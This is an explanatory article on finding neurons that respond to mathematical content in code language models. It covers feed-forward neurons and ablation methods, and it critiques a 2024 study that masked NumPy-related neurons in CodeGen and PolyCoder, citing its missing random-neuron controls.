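# Finding neurons that respond to mathematical content in code language models

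## Neurons, code models and what counts as mathematical content

A code language model is a neural network that predicts how program text continues. Programmers use such models to complete lines, write functions from descriptions and document existing code. Program text contains a good deal of mathematics, including expressions such as `x + 1`, matrix routines and comments that explain formulas. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies how neural networks work inside, have looked for individual units of the network that respond to this content. Their claims depend on how they define a unit and what they count as mathematical in a Python file.

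### From tokens to neurons

A tokenizer cuts a language model's input text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words, groups of digits or punctuation marks. For example, `y = x + 1` might become five tokens. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), transforms the vectors through a stack of layers, and produces a score for every token in its vocabulary. A final step converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, and repeats this across a very large body of text.

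That is the decoder-only design, the most common one. *Looking into Black Box Code Language Models* (Haider, Farooq and colleagues, 2024) also lists masked models such as CodeBERT, which fill in a missing token from the text on both sides, and encoder-decoder models such as CodeT5.

Some code language models are trained mainly on source code, and others are general models whose training text includes a lot of it, though the two groups overlap. Haider and colleagues studied two models of 2.7 billion parameters each. PolyCoder was trained on GitHub repositories in 12 programming languages. CodeGen-Mono was trained first on the Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection of mostly English text in which GitHub code makes up 7.6 per cent, then on code in six languages, and finally on Python alone. Even a model that specialises in Python may therefore have learned some of its mathematics from ordinary prose.

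Both are transformers, and a transformer layer has two parts. The attention block moves information between positions in the text, so that the vector at a closing bracket can include information about the opening one. The feed-forward block then works on each position separately. Each part adds its output to a running total at each position, called the residual stream. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write this as r⁽ⁱ⁾ = r⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + a⁽ⁱ⁾ + m⁽ⁱ⁾, where a⁽ⁱ⁾ is the attention output of layer i and m⁽ⁱ⁾ its feed-forward output. The neurons are in the feed-forward blocks, which contain about two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters.

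The standard formula for the block comes from Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*:

FF(x) = f(xKᵀ)V

Here x is the vector at one position, K and V are weight matrices with one row per neuron, and f is a simple non-linear function that acts on each number separately. The simplest choice of f is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Many language models, GPT-2 among them, use GELU instead, a smoothed version of ReLU that dips slightly below zero for some negative inputs. (The formula omits bias terms, which are constants that the block adds.) Written out neuron by neuron, the same thing is a sum:

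FF(x) = Σᵢ f(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

Row i of K is the key vector kᵢ of neuron i, and row i of V is its value vector vᵢ. The dot product x · kᵢ measures how well the input matches the key. The function f turns this product into the neuron's activation, a single number that sets how much of the value vector the neuron adds to the residual stream.

"Neuron" here refers only to these activations. The literature uses the word more loosely. For example, Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, apply it to one dimension of the output of any component, including attention heads. Under the narrow definition, the 16-layer model that Geva and colleagues examined had 4,096 neurons per layer, or 65,536 in total. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, counted between 229,376 and 350,208 in models of roughly two to four billion parameters.

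Most recent models use a gated version of the block, SwiGLU, in which each neuron has a second input vector gᵢ. Its activation is the product of x · gᵢ and Swish(x · kᵢ), where Swish is a smooth function similar to ReLU. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, also apply the key-and-value reading to these models. Unlike a ReLU activation, a gated activation can be negative, in which case the neuron subtracts a multiple of its value vector.

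### One neuron by hand

For an input x = (1, 2, −1) and a neuron with key vector k = (0.5, 1, 0), the dot product is 1 × 0.5 + 2 × 1 + (−1) × 0 = 2.5. ReLU leaves it unchanged, so the activation is 2.5 and the neuron adds 2.5v to the residual stream. If the second entry of x were −2, the dot product would be −1.5, the activation would be zero, and the neuron would add nothing. The third entry of x has no effect because the third entry of k is zero.

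To learn what a neuron contributes, researchers replace its activation with some other value, let the rest of the model run, and compare the outputs. This is ablation, and there are several candidates for the replacement:

- **Zero ablation** sets the activation to 0. The term 2.5v disappears.
- **Mean ablation** sets it to the neuron's average over some collection of inputs. If that average is 0.3, then 0.3v remains.
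- **Resampling ablation** uses the activation from a different input. With x′ = (2, 0, 5) the same neuron has an activation of 1, so v remains.

*Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) calls zero ablation the most common form and proposes another option, setting the neuron's activation to its most frequent value, on the grounds that activations often have one pronounced peak.

The choice of replacement value can change the result. Zero is arbitrary and may not be the neuron's resting value. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) warns that zeroing can push a model far from its normal states, so a drop in accuracy may partly reflect that disruption. Mean and resampling ablation keep the model closer to those states, but they remove only the information that varies across the chosen inputs. If a researcher averages a neuron's activation over only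 addition problems, the ablation removes information about which problem the model was given but keeps any signal that the problem is addition. Averaging over ordinary code would remove both.

Mean and resampling ablation are not interchangeable. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) explains that mean ablation inserts an average activation, while resampling ablation averages the effects of inserting many different activations that the network actually produces.

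The choice between zero and mean ablation matters more in some models than in others. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the accuracy losses from the two methods on grammar tasks. In Llama, Mistral and three other model families, the losses correlated at 0.988 or higher because the average activations are close to zero. In GPT-2, where the averages are often not close to zero, the correlation was 0.541. Older zero-ablation results from GPT-2-style models are therefore worth rechecking before anyone builds on them.

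### Four things a "mathematics neuron" might respond to

Consider a short Python function and its comment:

```python
def average(xs):
    # Arithmetic mean of the scores, e.g. average([17, 25]) = 21
    return np.sum(xs) / len(xs)
```

If a candidate mathematics neuron activates strongly somewhere in these lines, it might be responding to any of the following:

- **Notation.** The equals sign in the comment and the slash in the last line are symbols that mathematics uses. In a scientific document a LaTeX fraction such as `\frac{a}{b}` would belong here too (LaTeX is the markup language in which scientists typeset formulas).
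- **An operation or number being computed.** To predict the token `21` from the text before it, the model has to add 17 and 25 and halve the sum.
- **A numerical library call.** `np.sum` invokes NumPy, Python's standard library for numerical work.
- **A comment about mathematics.** "Arithmetic mean of the scores" is English prose with a mathematical subject.

Small edits separate these features. Changing 25 to 27 makes the correct answer 22 but leaves every symbol, call and word of prose in place. Writing "gives 21" instead of "= 21" removes the equals sign, but the sum still has to be calculated. Replacing `np.sum(xs)` with Python's built-in `sum(xs)` removes the library call and keeps the operation. If the comment began "Used on the results page", only the mathematical prose would be lost. We can learn much more about a neuron by comparing its activation before and after each edit than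 from one strong response to the original.

The same symbols also appear in code that involves no mathematics. `path = "scores.csv"` contains an equals sign, and `np.load` belongs to NumPy but opens a file. A neuron that activates on both `np.sum` and `np.load` is a NumPy neuron, but it could easily be mistaken for a mathematical one if most of the examples were sums and square roots.

The last line of the function is also easy to misinterpret, because a model that writes `np.sum(xs)` has not added the numbers. Python adds them later, when the program runs. Predicting the call requires knowing how programmers usually write an average, which is a different skill from arithmetic.

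### Recognising an equation and computing its answer

A network can recognise `86 + 15 =` as a sum from its general shape alone (digits, a plus sign, more digits, an equals sign). The same internal signal would work for any other sum. It is useful because it raises the probability that a number comes next, but predicting the right number requires something inside the model to differ between 86 + 15 and 86 + 16.

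Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, built their experiments on pairs like this one, where the notation stays the same but the answer changes from 101 to 102. They scored each neuron by the difference between its activations on the two inputs, multiplied by how sensitive the model's output is to that neuron. A neuron that merely detects equations has the same activation on both inputs (2.5 − 2.5 = 0), so it drops out of the ranking however strongly it activates. They tested six general models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters, on arithmetic in symbols, arithmetic in words ("One hundred thirty-two minus one hundred twenty-nine equals") and predicting the output of Python functions. Because the score is only a linear estimate, they also replaced the top neurons' activations with those from the other input in the pair, and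 got similar results with mean and zero ablation.

A model can also compute when the text contains no equation. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, searched Llama-3.1-8B, a general model, for groups of neurons that repeatedly influence the same predictions. They then zeroed each group to see whether the prediction changed, and zeroed nearly everything else in the same layers to see whether it stayed the same. One of the groups that passed both tests consists of eight neurons for addition. One of its test sentences has no plus or equals sign but mentions 43 active cases, "40 at the border and", and the intact model continues with "three". The model's first choice becomes "four" when the eight neurons are zeroed.

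The damaged model still produces a small number, so it can still predict that a number comes next but has lost the correct value. Damaging a group of 42 neurons for multiplication had the same effect. After "799 = 17 x", the model's answer changed from the correct 47 to 43.

A separate group of 11 neurons completes LaTeX commands. When Shilov and colleagues zeroed these neurons, the model followed a backslash with another backslash instead of `bar`, which is an error in notation. Each group passed its tests on its own kind of prompt, which is decent evidence that notation and computation rely on different neurons in this model. For the separation to be complete, removing the LaTeX group would also have to leave addition unharmed, and removing the addition group would have to leave LaTeX completion intact.

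### Why a concept need not have its own neuron

Finding these neurons is harder because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they activate for several unrelated features (properties of the input that the model represents). *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. Geva and colleagues had human experts read the 25 text prefixes that most activated each of 160 neurons, and the experts found an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron. Some of those patterns may be variants of one idea, so the figure is not a count of unrelated features, but it hardly suggests one concept per neuron.

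The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not quite at right angles to one another. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in small networks, including one that had to represent five features of varying importance in two dimensions. When all the features were present most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When features were absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

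Neighbouring feature directions in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart. If one feature is present with strength 1, a reading along either neighbour gives cos 72° ≈ 0.31, and a reading along either of the remaining two directions gives cos 144° ≈ −0.81. ReLU removes the negative readings, but the 0.31 remains as interference that the network has to filter out or tolerate. Two neighbouring features that occur together also interfere with each other's readings, but sparse features rarely occur together, which makes the arrangement worthwhile. A neuron aligned with one of the five features activates at 1 for that feature and at 0.31 for each neighbour, so it responds to three features.

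*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that when there are more features than neurons, some features must share neurons, by the pigeonhole principle. But f acts on each neuron separately, which makes the neuron axes special directions, and Elhage and colleagues argue that this encourages features to line up with them. Features don't have to line up, so "equation" might have its own neuron, or it might be a direction to which a hundred neurons each contribute a little, all of them also active for something else.

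A model's behavior can depend on a small group of neurons even when no single neuron in the group is essential. Shilov and colleagues found six neurons that make Llama-3.1-8B follow the article "an" with a word that begins with a vowel. Removing all six changed the probability of the model's first choice by 0.42 on average. Removing any one of them did almost nothing, so a researcher who ablated neurons one at a time would have concluded that none of the six mattered.

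This is perhaps less discouraging for people looking for neurons than it was a few years ago. Arora and colleagues found that about 200 neurons were enough to account almost perfectly for subject-verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B. They got a roughly equally compact account from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to re-express activations as a few active components. Ye and colleagues found those learned components only slightly easier to interpret than plain neurons. But neither result concerns mathematics, and the groups that Shilov and colleagues discovered explained a single layer's contribution on only 10.3 per cent of new prompts.

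Li and Subramani's work is more directly relevant because addition was one of their six tasks. For each example, they selected the top-scoring 10 per cent of neurons, then identified those that recurred in at least half of the task's examples. Across models and tasks, the recurring neurons made up a median of only 4 to 5 per cent of each example's set. Ablating them still reduced performance on their own task far more than ablating another task's neurons did. Two addition problems may therefore share a small set of neurons and otherwise use largely different ones, so it may make little sense to look for a single "addition neuron".

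### Precision and recall

Precision is the share of a neuron's activations that fall on the named concept. If a neuron activates on 200 tokens and 150 of them are inside equations, its precision for "equation" is 75 per cent. Recall is the share of the concept's occurrences on which the neuron activates. If the text contains 1,000 equation tokens, the same neuron's recall is 15 per cent.

Precision and recall both depend on what counts as an activation. For ReLU neurons, zero is a natural threshold, but a low one. In the model Geva and colleagues studied, 10 to 50 per cent of the neurons in a layer were above zero on a typical input. For GELU and gated neurons, the researcher has to choose a threshold, and a high one tends to raise precision and lower recall.

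Precision and recall also need different samples of text. To measure precision, Shilov and colleagues checked the prompts on which their "an" group passed the causal tests, and 99.7 per cent of them ended in "an". Recall depends on how many of all the prompts ending in "an" the group plays a part in. To test this, they drew 8,000 such prompts, whether or not the group had passed on them, and removed the group's six neurons on each. The prediction changed substantially on most of the prompts.

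## Searching CodeGen and PolyCoder by trigger, then masking the neurons found

Haider and colleagues published their study of CodeGen-Mono and PolyCoder in July 2024, when few people had looked inside the feed-forward blocks of code models. They wanted to know what these blocks store and whether a developer could edit part of it, for instance to make a model forget a deprecated library function. They labelled one neuron "math", and its triggers include a formula inside a comment. When they switched off neurons associated with NumPy, both models became worse at completing NumPy calls. Either result is easy to overinterpret without the details of the procedure.

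## Searching CodeGen and PolyCoder by trigger, then masking the neurons found

Haider and colleagues published their study of CodeGen-Mono and PolyCoder in July 2024, when few people had looked inside the feed-forward blocks of code models. They wanted to know what these blocks store and whether a developer could edit it, for instance to remove information about a deprecated library function. They labelled one of the neurons they found "math", and its triggers include a formula inside a comment. When they switched off neurons associated with NumPy, both models became worse at completing NumPy calls. Both results are easy to overinterpret without the details of the procedure.

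### From source files to triggers

Each model has 32 layers of 10,240 neurons, or 327,680 in total. Haider and colleagues call the neurons "keys", after their key vectors. They ran the search on CodeGen with Python, and on PolyCoder with Python, Go and Java:

1. They collected 5,000 files per language from GitHub repositories with at least 50 stars. This gave them about 1.5 million lines of Python, 2.2 million of Go and 0.6 million of Java.
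2. They fed the models code prefixes, such as `val = np.`, and computed x · k for every neuron on every prefix.
3. For each neuron, they kept the 50 prefixes with the highest values. These are its triggers.
4. They used regular expressions (text-matching patterns) to find neurons whose triggers mention a chosen API. An API, or application programming interface, is the set of functions that a library offers to other programs.
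5. Within each layer, they sorted the matching neurons into five groups by how many of the 50 triggers mentioned the API. They drew up to five neurons at random from each group and read the triggers themselves.

After step 5, they had 15 to 25 neurons per layer to read, or 480 to 800 for each API in each combination of model and language. Because they sorted before sampling, they saw neurons with many NumPy triggers as well as neurons with only a few.

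The patterns in step 4 may match more than intended. The NumPy pattern left 114,020 neurons, about 35 per cent of the total. Haider and colleagues print it as `np.`, and an unescaped dot in a regular expression matches any character, so the pattern matches `input` and `unpack` as well as `np.sin`. Likewise, `time.` matches `timeout`. The printed forms may be shorthand, since the Java pattern `.equals(` has an unclosed parenthesis and would make Python's regular-expression engine stop with an error. But if the NumPy filter ran as printed, some of those neurons may have nothing to do with NumPy.

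### What the neurons responded to in each layer

These are the published examples most relevant to mathematics, numbers and comments:

| Layer | Model and language | Label | One of the triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | PolyCoder, Python | keyword "add" | `add_image_summaries=True` |
| 8 | PolyCoder, Python | keyword "randn" | `np.random.randn(10,) * 0.1` |
| 14 | CodeGen, Python | math | `m = np.max(np.abs(covmean.imag))` |
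| 15 | PolyCoder, Python | load and save | `test_labels = np.load(file_obj)` |
| 22 | PolyCoder, Go | setting flag values | `SYS_PPOLL = 336` |
| 30 | PolyCoder, Go | comments | `// Invariant: we have a 4-byte match at s, and` |
| 31 | PolyCoder, Python | declarations with arrays | `labels = tf.constant([1, 2], dtype=tf.int32)` |
| 32 | CodeGen, Python | loss concepts | `(l_d_real + l_d_fake).backward()` |

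Haider and colleagues concluded that lower layers capture keywords and short strings, while higher layers capture topics. The division is not sharp, since in layer 8 of PolyCoder the published Go and Python neurons respond to single keywords, while a Java neuron responds to errors and exceptions in several wordings.

Later work also found that syntax comes first, but that it returns near the output, presumably because the model has to write valid code. In *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, Yin, Gu and Shen (2025) trained a probe (a simple classifier) on each layer of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B to predict the grammatical role of each token, such as a loop or a binary operation. The probes did best in the earliest layers and worst around layer 9 of Llama and layer 36 of Qwen, then improved again towards the output. In the middle layers, the same algorithm written in two languages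 produced very similar internal states. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) similarly found neurons exclusive to a single programming language in the top layers of Llama 3.1.

The "math" neuron is number 3187 in layer 14 of CodeGen. Besides the trigger in the table, Haider and colleagues show `np.sin(pi * x / 2) + np.finfo(np.float32).eps)` and a comment containing |B − A∗W|², which they call an equation although it has no equals sign. The comment is the most interesting of the three because it contains no NumPy call, so the neuron can't simply be matching the library's name.

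This is the closest the study comes to finding an equation neuron, but the evidence is only three of the neuron's 50 triggers. Haider and colleagues chose the three to illustrate the main pattern and don't report how many of the other 47 fit it. "Math" would be a reasonable description of what activates the neuron most strongly if 45 of those were formulas, but the neuron would look polysemantic if only ten were. Haider and colleagues only read the triggers. Shortening and altering them would show which parts matter.

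Other labels also allow more than one reading. The comment neuron's three published triggers cover both of Go's comment styles (`//` and `/*`), which is decent evidence that it doesn't only detect a pair of slashes. But all three triggers also contain the word "we", so the neuron might respond to explanatory English rather than to comments. None of the three is about mathematics. The "add" neuron responds to a word in function and variable names, and none of its published triggers involves a sum.

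The trigger for the "loss" neuron in layer 32 ends in `math.ceil(math.log(sr_factor,1 / self.scale_factor))`. Haider and colleagues appear to mean this line when they mention a loss function written out by hand. A loss function measures a model's error during training, but this mathematical expression calculates how many times something must grow by a fixed factor to reach a target size.

They also list three polysemantic neurons, whose triggers they consider unrelated. For neuron 1187 in layer 18, the triggers are a line that reads labels from a buffer, a line that converts angles to an array, and a call to `array_frombytes`. Another reader could describe all three as converting data to arrays and count the neuron as monosemantic. None of the published labels describes calculating an arithmetic result.

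### Accuracy after masking

To mask a neuron, Haider and colleagues set its key vector to zero, so that x · k is zero for every input. They tested each model on 10,000 lines that use the API. In Python and Go, the model had to predict the token straight after the library name, for example `array` after `val = np.`. In Java, it had to predict the method name itself, such as `.equals(`. They then tested ordinary next-token prediction on 10,000 lines that do not use the API. Accuracies are percentages, with the change in points in brackets:

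| Model and language | API | Accuracy on the API | Accuracy on other code |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen, Python | `np.` | 61.06 → 41.07 (−19.99) | 61.53 → 58.10 (−3.43) |
| CodeGen, Python | `torch.` | 59.32 → 48.36 (−10.96) | 61.74 → 60.70 (−1.04) |
| PolyCoder, Python | `np.` | 55.19 → 41.26 (−13.93) | 80.18 → 76.18 (−4.00) |
| PolyCoder, Python | `torch.` | 54.61 → 34.77 (−19.84) | 79.92 → 77.38 (−2.54) |
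| PolyCoder, Go | `log.` | 69.23 → 62.13 (−7.10) | 71.52 → 70.60 (−0.92) |
| PolyCoder, Go | `time.` | 67.23 → 35.42 (−31.81) | 71.52 → 64.56 (−6.96) |
| PolyCoder, Java | `.equals(` | 75.59 → 63.09 (−12.50) | 79.91 → 77.87 (−2.04) |
| PolyCoder, Java | `.get(` | 47.67 → 23.52 (−24.15) | 79.77 → 68.87 (−10.90) |

(For `torch.` in PolyCoder, the original table prints a loss of 4.0 points on other code, but its own accuracies give 2.54.)

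In every row, performance drops more on the API than on other code, about twice as much for `.get(` and about ten times as much for `torch.` in CodeGen. Haider and colleagues conclude that knowledge of an API is localised and that a developer could edit it without harming general performance. That fits the result for `log.`, but a loss of almost 11 points on unrelated Java is more than a minor side effect.

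The two accuracy columns also measure different tasks. Choosing the right function after `np.` is often hard, while ordinary lines contain many easy tokens, such as closing brackets. Masking may affect hard predictions more than easy ones, so API accuracy would fall further even if the masking harmed the model evenly. A fairer comparison would test the token after the dot in calls to other libraries. The test lines also came from the same collection of files as the triggers, and Haider and colleagues mention no separate test set.

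### How many neurons, and compared with what

Haider and colleagues masked a neuron if the API appeared among its 50 triggers. They give no minimum number of matches. Taken literally, this rule required only one, so the NumPy experiment could have masked as many as 114,020 neurons. But they also write that they deactivated only a small percentage of neurons and left polysemantic ones active. They don't explain how they recognised polysemantic neurons among so many candidates, or report how many neurons they masked in any of the eight experiments.

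This matters because removing more neurons generally hurts performance on everything more, which may partly explain the results. Masking the neurons for `time.` and `.get(`, the two APIs with the largest losses, also caused the largest losses on other code. Masking those for `log.`, the API with the smallest loss, caused the smallest.

The standard check is to mask an equal number of randomly chosen neurons and repeat both tests. The observed 20-point drop in CodeGen's NumPy score would be strong evidence that the selected neurons matter more than others if random masking lowered the score by one point, but very weak evidence if it lowered the score by 18. Haider and colleagues report no such control, so their results don't show whether the selected neurons matter more than random ones.

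A few months earlier, Pochinkov and Schoots (2024) had removed coding ability from general models in *Dissecting Language Models*, using random pruning as a baseline. They ranked each neuron by its average absolute activation on code divided by its average on other text. A neuron that averages 0.6 on code and 0.2 on text scores 3, while one that averages 0.9 on both scores 1 and is a poor candidate despite being more active. The NumPy filter does not correct for neurons that are active on all kinds of text. In the largest OPT model, pruning by this score cut accuracy by about 35 per cent on code and 5 per cent on general text. Python was harder to separate from other code than code was from text.

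The best-controlled evidence from code models comes from Yin and colleagues, who looked for neurons specific to a programming language. They scored each neuron by the average of |a| × |∂L/∂a|, where a is its activation and L is the model's prediction error. The gradient, ∂L/∂a, measures how much the error changes when the activation changes slightly. A neuron with activation 2 and gradient 0.1 scores 0.2, so it ranks below one with activation 0.5 and gradient 0.8, which scores 0.4. A neuron counted as specific to a language if its score for that language was at least 1.5 times its score for any other.

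They set the selected activations to zero and asked the models to solve programming problems, allowing three attempts at each. These are the relative changes in the success rate of Llama-3.1-8B on the language in question:

| Language | Neurons removed | Selected neurons | Equally many random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 2,290 | −85.9% | −34.6% |
| Java | 1,008 | −44.4% | +3.7% |
| Python | 4,656 | −82.9% | −18.4% |
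| Go | 315 | −87.7% | −5.3% |
| JavaScript | 1,148 | −43.3% | −1.5% |

Disabling the selected neurons clearly does more damage here than disabling random ones, which supports the general idea behind the 2024 study. (Yin and colleagues use "neuron" more broadly, to include units in the attention blocks.) But disabling 2,290 random neurons, about 0.17 per cent of the total, still reduced the model's C++ performance by a third. CodeGen's accuracy on NumPy also fell by about a third in relative terms. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because writing a whole program that passes its tests is much more fragile than predicting one token, but a drop as large as CodeGen's clearly needs a control.

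One random set of neurons is not enough for comparison. Masking 2,290 random neurons cut JavaScript performance by 38.8 per cent, while masking a different random set of 4,656 cut it by 8.9 per cent. Several random sets would show how much the effect varies by chance. The random neurons should also match the selected ones in layer and typical activation, because zeroing a neuron whose activation is already near zero changes little, whatever the neuron represents.

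Yin and colleagues also tested an older selection method based only on how often a neuron activates for each language. It failed, since zeroing the 1,693 neurons it picked for Java slightly improved the model's Java. Haider and colleagues also selected neurons by activation alone, but they used the strongest triggers rather than frequencies, so this result casts some doubt on their method but does not refute their results.

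### What a fall in NumPy accuracy means

If someone repeated the experiment with proper controls and got the same numbers, the result would show that these neurons help the model predict NumPy tokens, but not that they represent numerical computation.

Predicting `array` after `val = np.`, like predicting a call to `np.sum`, takes knowledge of how programmers write NumPy code, not arithmetic. Masking the neurons would lower the score if they detected the letters `np`, raised the probability of `array` and `zeros`, or were active throughout data-science code, even if they did not distinguish a sine from a sum.

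The explanations imply different results on other code. Neurons that represent numerical computation should also matter for `math.sqrt`, for a plain `total / count`, and perhaps for the result of a sum in a comment. They should matter much less for `np.load`, which opens a file. We would expect the reverse for neurons tied to the library. Haider and colleagues measured none of these cases separately, and an average over 10,000 mixed lines can easily hide differences between them. If arithmetic made up 2 per cent of the tokens and accuracy on it fell from 60 to 10 per cent, the overall average would fall by one point, which is less than the 3.43 points CodeGen lost on other code.

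They masked the neurons for NumPy and for PyTorch, another library for numerical work, whose calls begin with `torch.`, but they don't report how masking one library's neurons affected performance on the other. If masking the NumPy neurons reduced performance on both libraries equally, those neurons might represent numerical work in general, or they might just help with library calls of any kind. Testing a third library with no mathematics in it would help to tell these explanations apart.

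Some evidence suggests that models do share knowledge between APIs. In *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied how to update a model's knowledge of outdated functions, the same practical problem that had motivated the 2024 study. They tried ten editing methods on three code models of 1.3 to 3 billion parameters. The most effective method, AdaLoRA, also changed the models' answers on unrelated code. Lin and colleagues then used gradients to separate layers important for every API from layers important only for the target, and edited only the second group. This improved preservation of unrelated behaviour by 45.5 to 79.1 per cent, depending on the model. Updating an API without changing unrelated behaviour therefore looks more achievable than it did in 2024, but it took more than finding where the API appears. AdaLoRA also edits the attention blocks, which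 Haider and colleagues did not mask.

A single neuron can also respond to both code and numbers. *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention* (Li, Sun and Weng, 2025) examined two neurons in Gemma-2b, a general model, while the model solved school mathematics problems and wrote Python. Both activated strongly on programming keywords, operators and parentheses, and positively on number tokens. Masking them to remove coding ability might also damage the handling of numbers, and the resulting arithmetic errors could make the neurons look like mathematics neurons.

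### The value that replaces the activation

Ablating a neuron can disrupt the rest of the model as well as remove information. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* treats this disruption as added noise, which should be smallest when the replacement is close to the neuron's resting value. The paper proposes peak ablation, which estimates the resting value by sorting the neuron's activations into narrow bins and taking the midpoint of the fullest one. For example, if a neuron's activation is 0.4 on 90 per cent of tokens and 5 on the rest, peak ablation replaces it with about 0.4. Mean ablation would use 0.86 and zero ablation would use 0, and the neuron never takes either value.

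The experiment removed randomly chosen units from the attention blocks of two general language models. With half the units gone, next-token accuracy depended heavily on what replaced them:

| Replacement | OPT 1.3B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 55.05% | 60.05% |
| Peak | 44.54% | 51.30% |
| Mean | 42.39% | 49.71% |
| Zero | 41.77% | 48.03% |
| Resampling | 25.97–29.90% | 17.93–27.01% |

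Ablating half the units in Mistral therefore lowered accuracy by 9 to 42 points, depending on the replacement value. The resampled values came from random characters, random tokens or generated text, which is harsher than the usual practice of taking them from a similar input. Peak ablation did not always preserve the most accuracy. In RoBERTa, a model that fills in masked words, setting units to zero did better once 90 per cent of them were ablated (11.20 against 6.37 per cent accuracy). These were attention units, so the numbers don't carry over to feed-forward neurons, but they show that an accuracy loss depends on both the neurons ablated and the replacement value.

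Haider and colleagues tested only one replacement for a neuron's activation, which they produced by setting its key vector to zero. The activation then becomes f(0), which is zero for both ReLU and GELU. If the block has a bias term b, the activation becomes the constant f(b). Pochinkov and Schoots set both the weights and the bias to zero, while Haider and colleagues mention only the weights. Repeating the NumPy test with mean and peak values would show how much of the 20-point loss depends on the replacement value.

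Haider has since moved away from masking whole neurons. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) recorded how strongly each unit of a layer's hidden state (not its feed-forward neurons) responded to each of several concepts, then zeroed a unit only when its value fell within 2.5 standard deviations of its average for the target concept. On news topics in Llama-3.2-3B, masking whole units lowered accuracy by 93 points on the target topic and 66 points on the other topics. Masking by range lowered accuracy on the target topic by the same amount, but on the other topics by 48 points. That loss on the other topics is still large, though it varies by model. In GPT-2, which had extra training on the classification task, it was only about 6 points. Haider and colleagues suggest that models without such training are more vulnerable.

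Mean replacement was no safer than zeroing there either. Replacing whole units with their means raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by 7.4 to 8.8, while zeroing them raised it by 4.6 to 5.8.

### When other components take over

Ablation can also underestimate a neuron's importance. Pochinkov and Schoots warn that after they prune one part of a model, a "backup" part often completes the task, and they cite *The Hydra Effect* on such self-repair.

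Suppose neuron A in layer 14 raises the probability of `array` after `np.`, and neuron B in layer 20 does the same only when A is inactive. Masking A activates B, so accuracy hardly changes. Masking B alone changes nothing because A is still active. As with the six "an" neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, only masking A and B together would show that they matter. Recording B's activation before and after masking A would reveal the compensation. If B were equally active in both cases, the two neurons would be redundant instead.

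Only later layers can compensate for a masked neuron, because the neurons in one feed-forward block all receive the same input and cannot respond to one another. For the "math" neuron in layer 14, that leaves 18 layers. Haider and colleagues also found that when they converted the output of CodeGen's early layers directly into a token, it did not match the model's final prediction until about layer 16, so plenty of processing remains after layer 14 to make up for the loss.

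The researchers masked neurons in all 32 layers at once, which removed many possible backups, yet CodeGen still chose the right NumPy token 41 per cent of the time. They suggest that 50 triggers per neuron were too few to find every relevant neuron, and that the polysemantic neurons they left unmasked may have helped. The attention blocks were also intact. A model with little knowledge of NumPy could score fairly well by guessing `array`, because it is such a common continuation. A baseline that always answers `array` would show how much of the 41 per cent such guessing could explain.

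To account for possible backup neurons, Pochinkov and Schoots pruned 2 per cent of the neurons at a time and recalculated every score on the pruned model, so that a neuron that had become important could enter the ranking. This worked slightly better than removing the same total share in one step.

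## Trimming and altering a trigger to find what the neuron needs

The three published triggers of CodeGen's "math" neuron all contain formulas, but they are also packed with symbols and look like scientific code. Because these properties occur together, any of them could be causing the high activation, and the triggers alone don't show which. To find out, researchers have to change the text and run the model again.

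### Shortening a trigger while the activation holds

Alex Foote automated this for a hackathon, and the organisers published a summary in *results from the interpretability hackathon*. His program takes a text that strongly activates a neuron, extracts the core sentence and removes words one by one to find the shortest piece that activates the neuron about as strongly and in a similar pattern. Foote calls this piece a minimal activating example. BERT, a model that fills in missing words, then suggests likely replacements for each remaining word, and the program measures the activation again to separate the variants that still activate the neuron from those that don't.

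Foote's published example is neuron 1794 in layer 3 of an eight-layer language model:

| Variant | Activation |
|---|---|
| `.](bjc201156f1){#fig1` | 2.90 |
| `.](bjc201256f1)fig1` | 2.90 |
| `.](bjc201256f1]fig1` | 2.90 |
| `.](bjc201256f1){#;` | 2.90 |
| `.](bjc201256f1){#}` | 2.90 |
| `(bjc201256f1){#fig1` | 0.04 |
| `#bjc201256f1){#fig1` | 0.05 |
| `.](\\){#fig1` | 0.03 |
| `.](thumb){#fig1` | 0.02 |

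The text looks like a link to a figure in a scientific article. The activation almost disappears without the opening `.]`, even when the file name is intact. It also disappears when `thumb` replaces the file name and the punctuation stays. So the neuron needs both the punctuation and something about the name. The ending `{#fig1` makes no difference, although someone reading a list of triggers could easily mistake it for the main pattern.

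Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who judged the entries, liked the project but pointed out a mistake. The model reads from left to right, so the activation at the fifth token depends only on the first five tokens. Cutting or changing anything after the activating token can't affect it. (This doesn't apply to masked models such as CodeBERT.)

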